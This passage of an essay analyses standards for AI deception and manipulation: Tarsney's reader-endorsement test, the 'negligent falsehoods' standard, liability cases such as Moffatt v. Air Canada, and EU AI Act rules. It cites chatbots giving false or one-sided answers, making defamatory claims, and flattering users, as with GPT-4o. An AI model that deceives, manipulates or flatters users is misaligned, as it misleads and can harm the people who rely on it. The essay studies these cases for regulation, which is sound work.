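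In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed claims that the app's design was defective, but not claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the output was speech or whether it contributed to the boy's death.

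Proving that nobody speaks through a chatbot would not settle whether the First Amendment protects its output. If the amendment partly protects people's interest in reading what they choose, it might protect text that has no speaker.

### A standard based on what readers would endorse

These cases concern harm that a law already recognised. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a more general standard for machine output. Under this standard, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move a reader's beliefs away from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. In these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it.

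Tarsney doesn't require the statement to be false or the program to have beliefs or intentions, so an answer that is true but one-sided can count as deceptive. In one of his examples, a car manufacturer mentions that its vehicle won a safety award but not that a competitor's car won another award from a more credible organisation. Suppose a chatbot gives a buyer the same partial answer, and her estimate of the chance that the first car is safer rises from 50% to 70%. If she would settle on 30% after seeing all the evidence, the answer has moved her from 20 points away from that figure to 40, so it counts as deceptive.

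Her beliefs could also end up closer to the ones she would endorse. If all the evidence would lead her to 65%, the answer has moved her from 15 points away to 5, so it is not deceptive, even though it left out just as much. A more enthusiastic answer that raised her to 90% would be deceptive, because it would leave her 25 points away. By this standard, a one-sided answer risks deceiving but does not always do so, and the same answer may deceive one buyer but not another.

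In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) would judge the statement instead. As Tarsney explains, they want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as "unacceptably likely to be false". The Sydney sentence is a negligent falsehood, at least for a recent model, but the remark about the safety award isn't. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could catch subtler deception by questioning a truthful system. For example, a buyer might ask it whether she would change her mind if she researched the cars for a day.

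This would help a buyer who thought to ask, but Tarsney points out that people often cannot question an advertisement, and that a capable system might steer them away from the right questions. His standard also covers selected evidence, such as the number sequences that made Batista and Griffiths' participants more confident in a wrong rule without telling them anything false. But the standard of Evans and colleagues is much easier to check, because an examiner can compare a statement with the evidence and doesn't need to find out what anyone would think after a day's research.

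### Honest mistakes and relevant information

Tarsney's standard counts honest mistakes as deception. If it applied to animals, even the capuchin's mistaken alarm call would be deceptive. Tarsney can fairly reply that he is proposing a rule for AI systems, not analysing the ordinary word. But if a chatbot is officially labelled "deceptive", the company behind it and its customers will take the label as an accusation. "Misleading", which Tarsney also uses, would avoid much of this problem.

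A true statement that leaves nothing out can also count as deceptive. In 1980, most published research blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Suppose a program had told a patient then, without giving evidence, that bacteria cause many ulcers, as researchers later discovered. The claim was true, but believing it would have moved her away from what she would have endorsed after reading everything available at the time.

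Tarsney does not assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well. If a man would still think the moon landings were staged after months with all the records, a chatbot that talks him out of it seems to count as deceiving him under Tarsney's standard, while one that agrees with him does not. The same would apply to a user whose delusion no evidence can shift. Tarsney based the standard on people's own judgment because the alternative is to let developers or regulators decide what everyone should believe. He wants to rule out, for example, a chatbot that hides vaccines' side effects so that more people will correctly believe vaccines are safe. His reason is good for most political questions, but it is of little use for someone who is ill.

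Somebody must also decide which information is relevant. The public record on vaccines includes thousands of studies and many false claims, and no one could read it all. An examiner who chose what to show people, and in what order, could influence what they endorse. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers can approximate in practice, so that they can measure what people endorse instead of guessing. But he estimates that testing one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies release many versions.

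### Stricter rules for machines

Tarsney gives several reasons for holding AI systems to a higher standard than people. Human norms permit mild deception. We expect a lawyer to say she is confident her client will win, and an advertiser to mention only a product's strengths. People can allow for this because they understand one another and are fairly evenly matched. An AI system could write a different message for each of millions of people, or pose as a crowd on social media. People may also trust it so much that they stop checking what it tells them. Tarsney relies on his navigation app so completely that it could easily send him past particular billboards.

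The persuasion experiments support only part of this. Tailoring messages to the reader added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, but chatbots could produce far more claims than people in the same time. The volume of output therefore looks like a better reason for strict rules than personalisation. Tarsney also quotes three practical reasons from Evans and colleagues. AI systems might be able to meet higher standards consistently, their "right to lie" matters less than a person's, and checking their statements could take fewer resources.

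Even so, Tarsney would rather add information to misleading output than ban it all. He proposes that generated text carry a record of the exact model version, the prompt, and the model's full output before anyone edited it. He also proposes "defensive systems", programs trained to recognise misleading statements and add what is missing. Such a program might add a note about the competitor's award for the car buyer.

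These requirements go well beyond the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, which require chatbots to make clear that they are not human and publishers to label deepfakes. Breaking those rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, according to JURIST. A record of the prompt would have exposed the hidden instructions in the autocomplete experiments, but not a bias acquired in training. In those experiments, even telling people about the bias did not detectably reduce its effect. Tarsney admits that enforcement is also difficult once anyone can run a capable model on their own computer.

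A defensive system would have to decide what is relevant, so it could introduce its own bias. Tarsney suggests training it on ratings from a random sample of the population to keep it politically neutral. But random raters can also prefer a confident mistake to a dull truth, as the experiments on training with human approval found. He also mentions a better option, which is to reward comments that bring people's beliefs closer to the results of careful inquiry, but this would again require the slow and expensive measurements.

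### Wrong, blame and repair

When someone tells a successful lie, people usually judge that he has wronged the person who believed him, is to blame, and should put things right. If nobody intended to mislead, each of these judgments needs a separate justification.

A reader is wronged if someone owed her better information than she got. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, and he would have had a claim to a correct answer even if the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly. Someone who asks a free chatbot for the capital of Australia and gets a wrong answer has a weaker claim, though she is just as mistaken. The person wronged may be someone other than the reader. Riehl never believed the chatbot's false claim that Walters had embezzled money, and any complaint about it belonged to Walters.

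Blame depends on what people knew and what they did about it. The tribunal blamed Air Canada for not taking reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy, but the Georgia court found no such failure by OpenAI. A company can also deserve blame when no reader has been misled, for instance if it tells a chatbot to lie about a product and nobody believes the lie.

The law can require someone to repair harm even if they were not to blame for it. Under the EU's new directive on defective products, which covers software, a manufacturer may have to compensate an injured person even if she doesn't prove that it was careless. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's, so he would still have needed to show negligence or rely on some other law.

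A duty to prevent harm can begin after the mistake is made. Whether or not OpenAI was reckless in releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had a duty to stop the flattery once its staff noticed it.

The AI Act uses a single ban both to prevent harm and to punish companies, which helps explain why the Commission's guidelines include the provider's precautions in the definition of manipulation. It would be unfair to fine a company 7% of its turnover for an effect it could not have foreseen and had tried to prevent. But an order to correct the chatbot would still be justified, because the next user will be just as likely to follow its advice. Lawmakers could let authorities order a correction based on the effect alone, and reserve fines for companies that could have foreseen the harm and did too little to prevent it.
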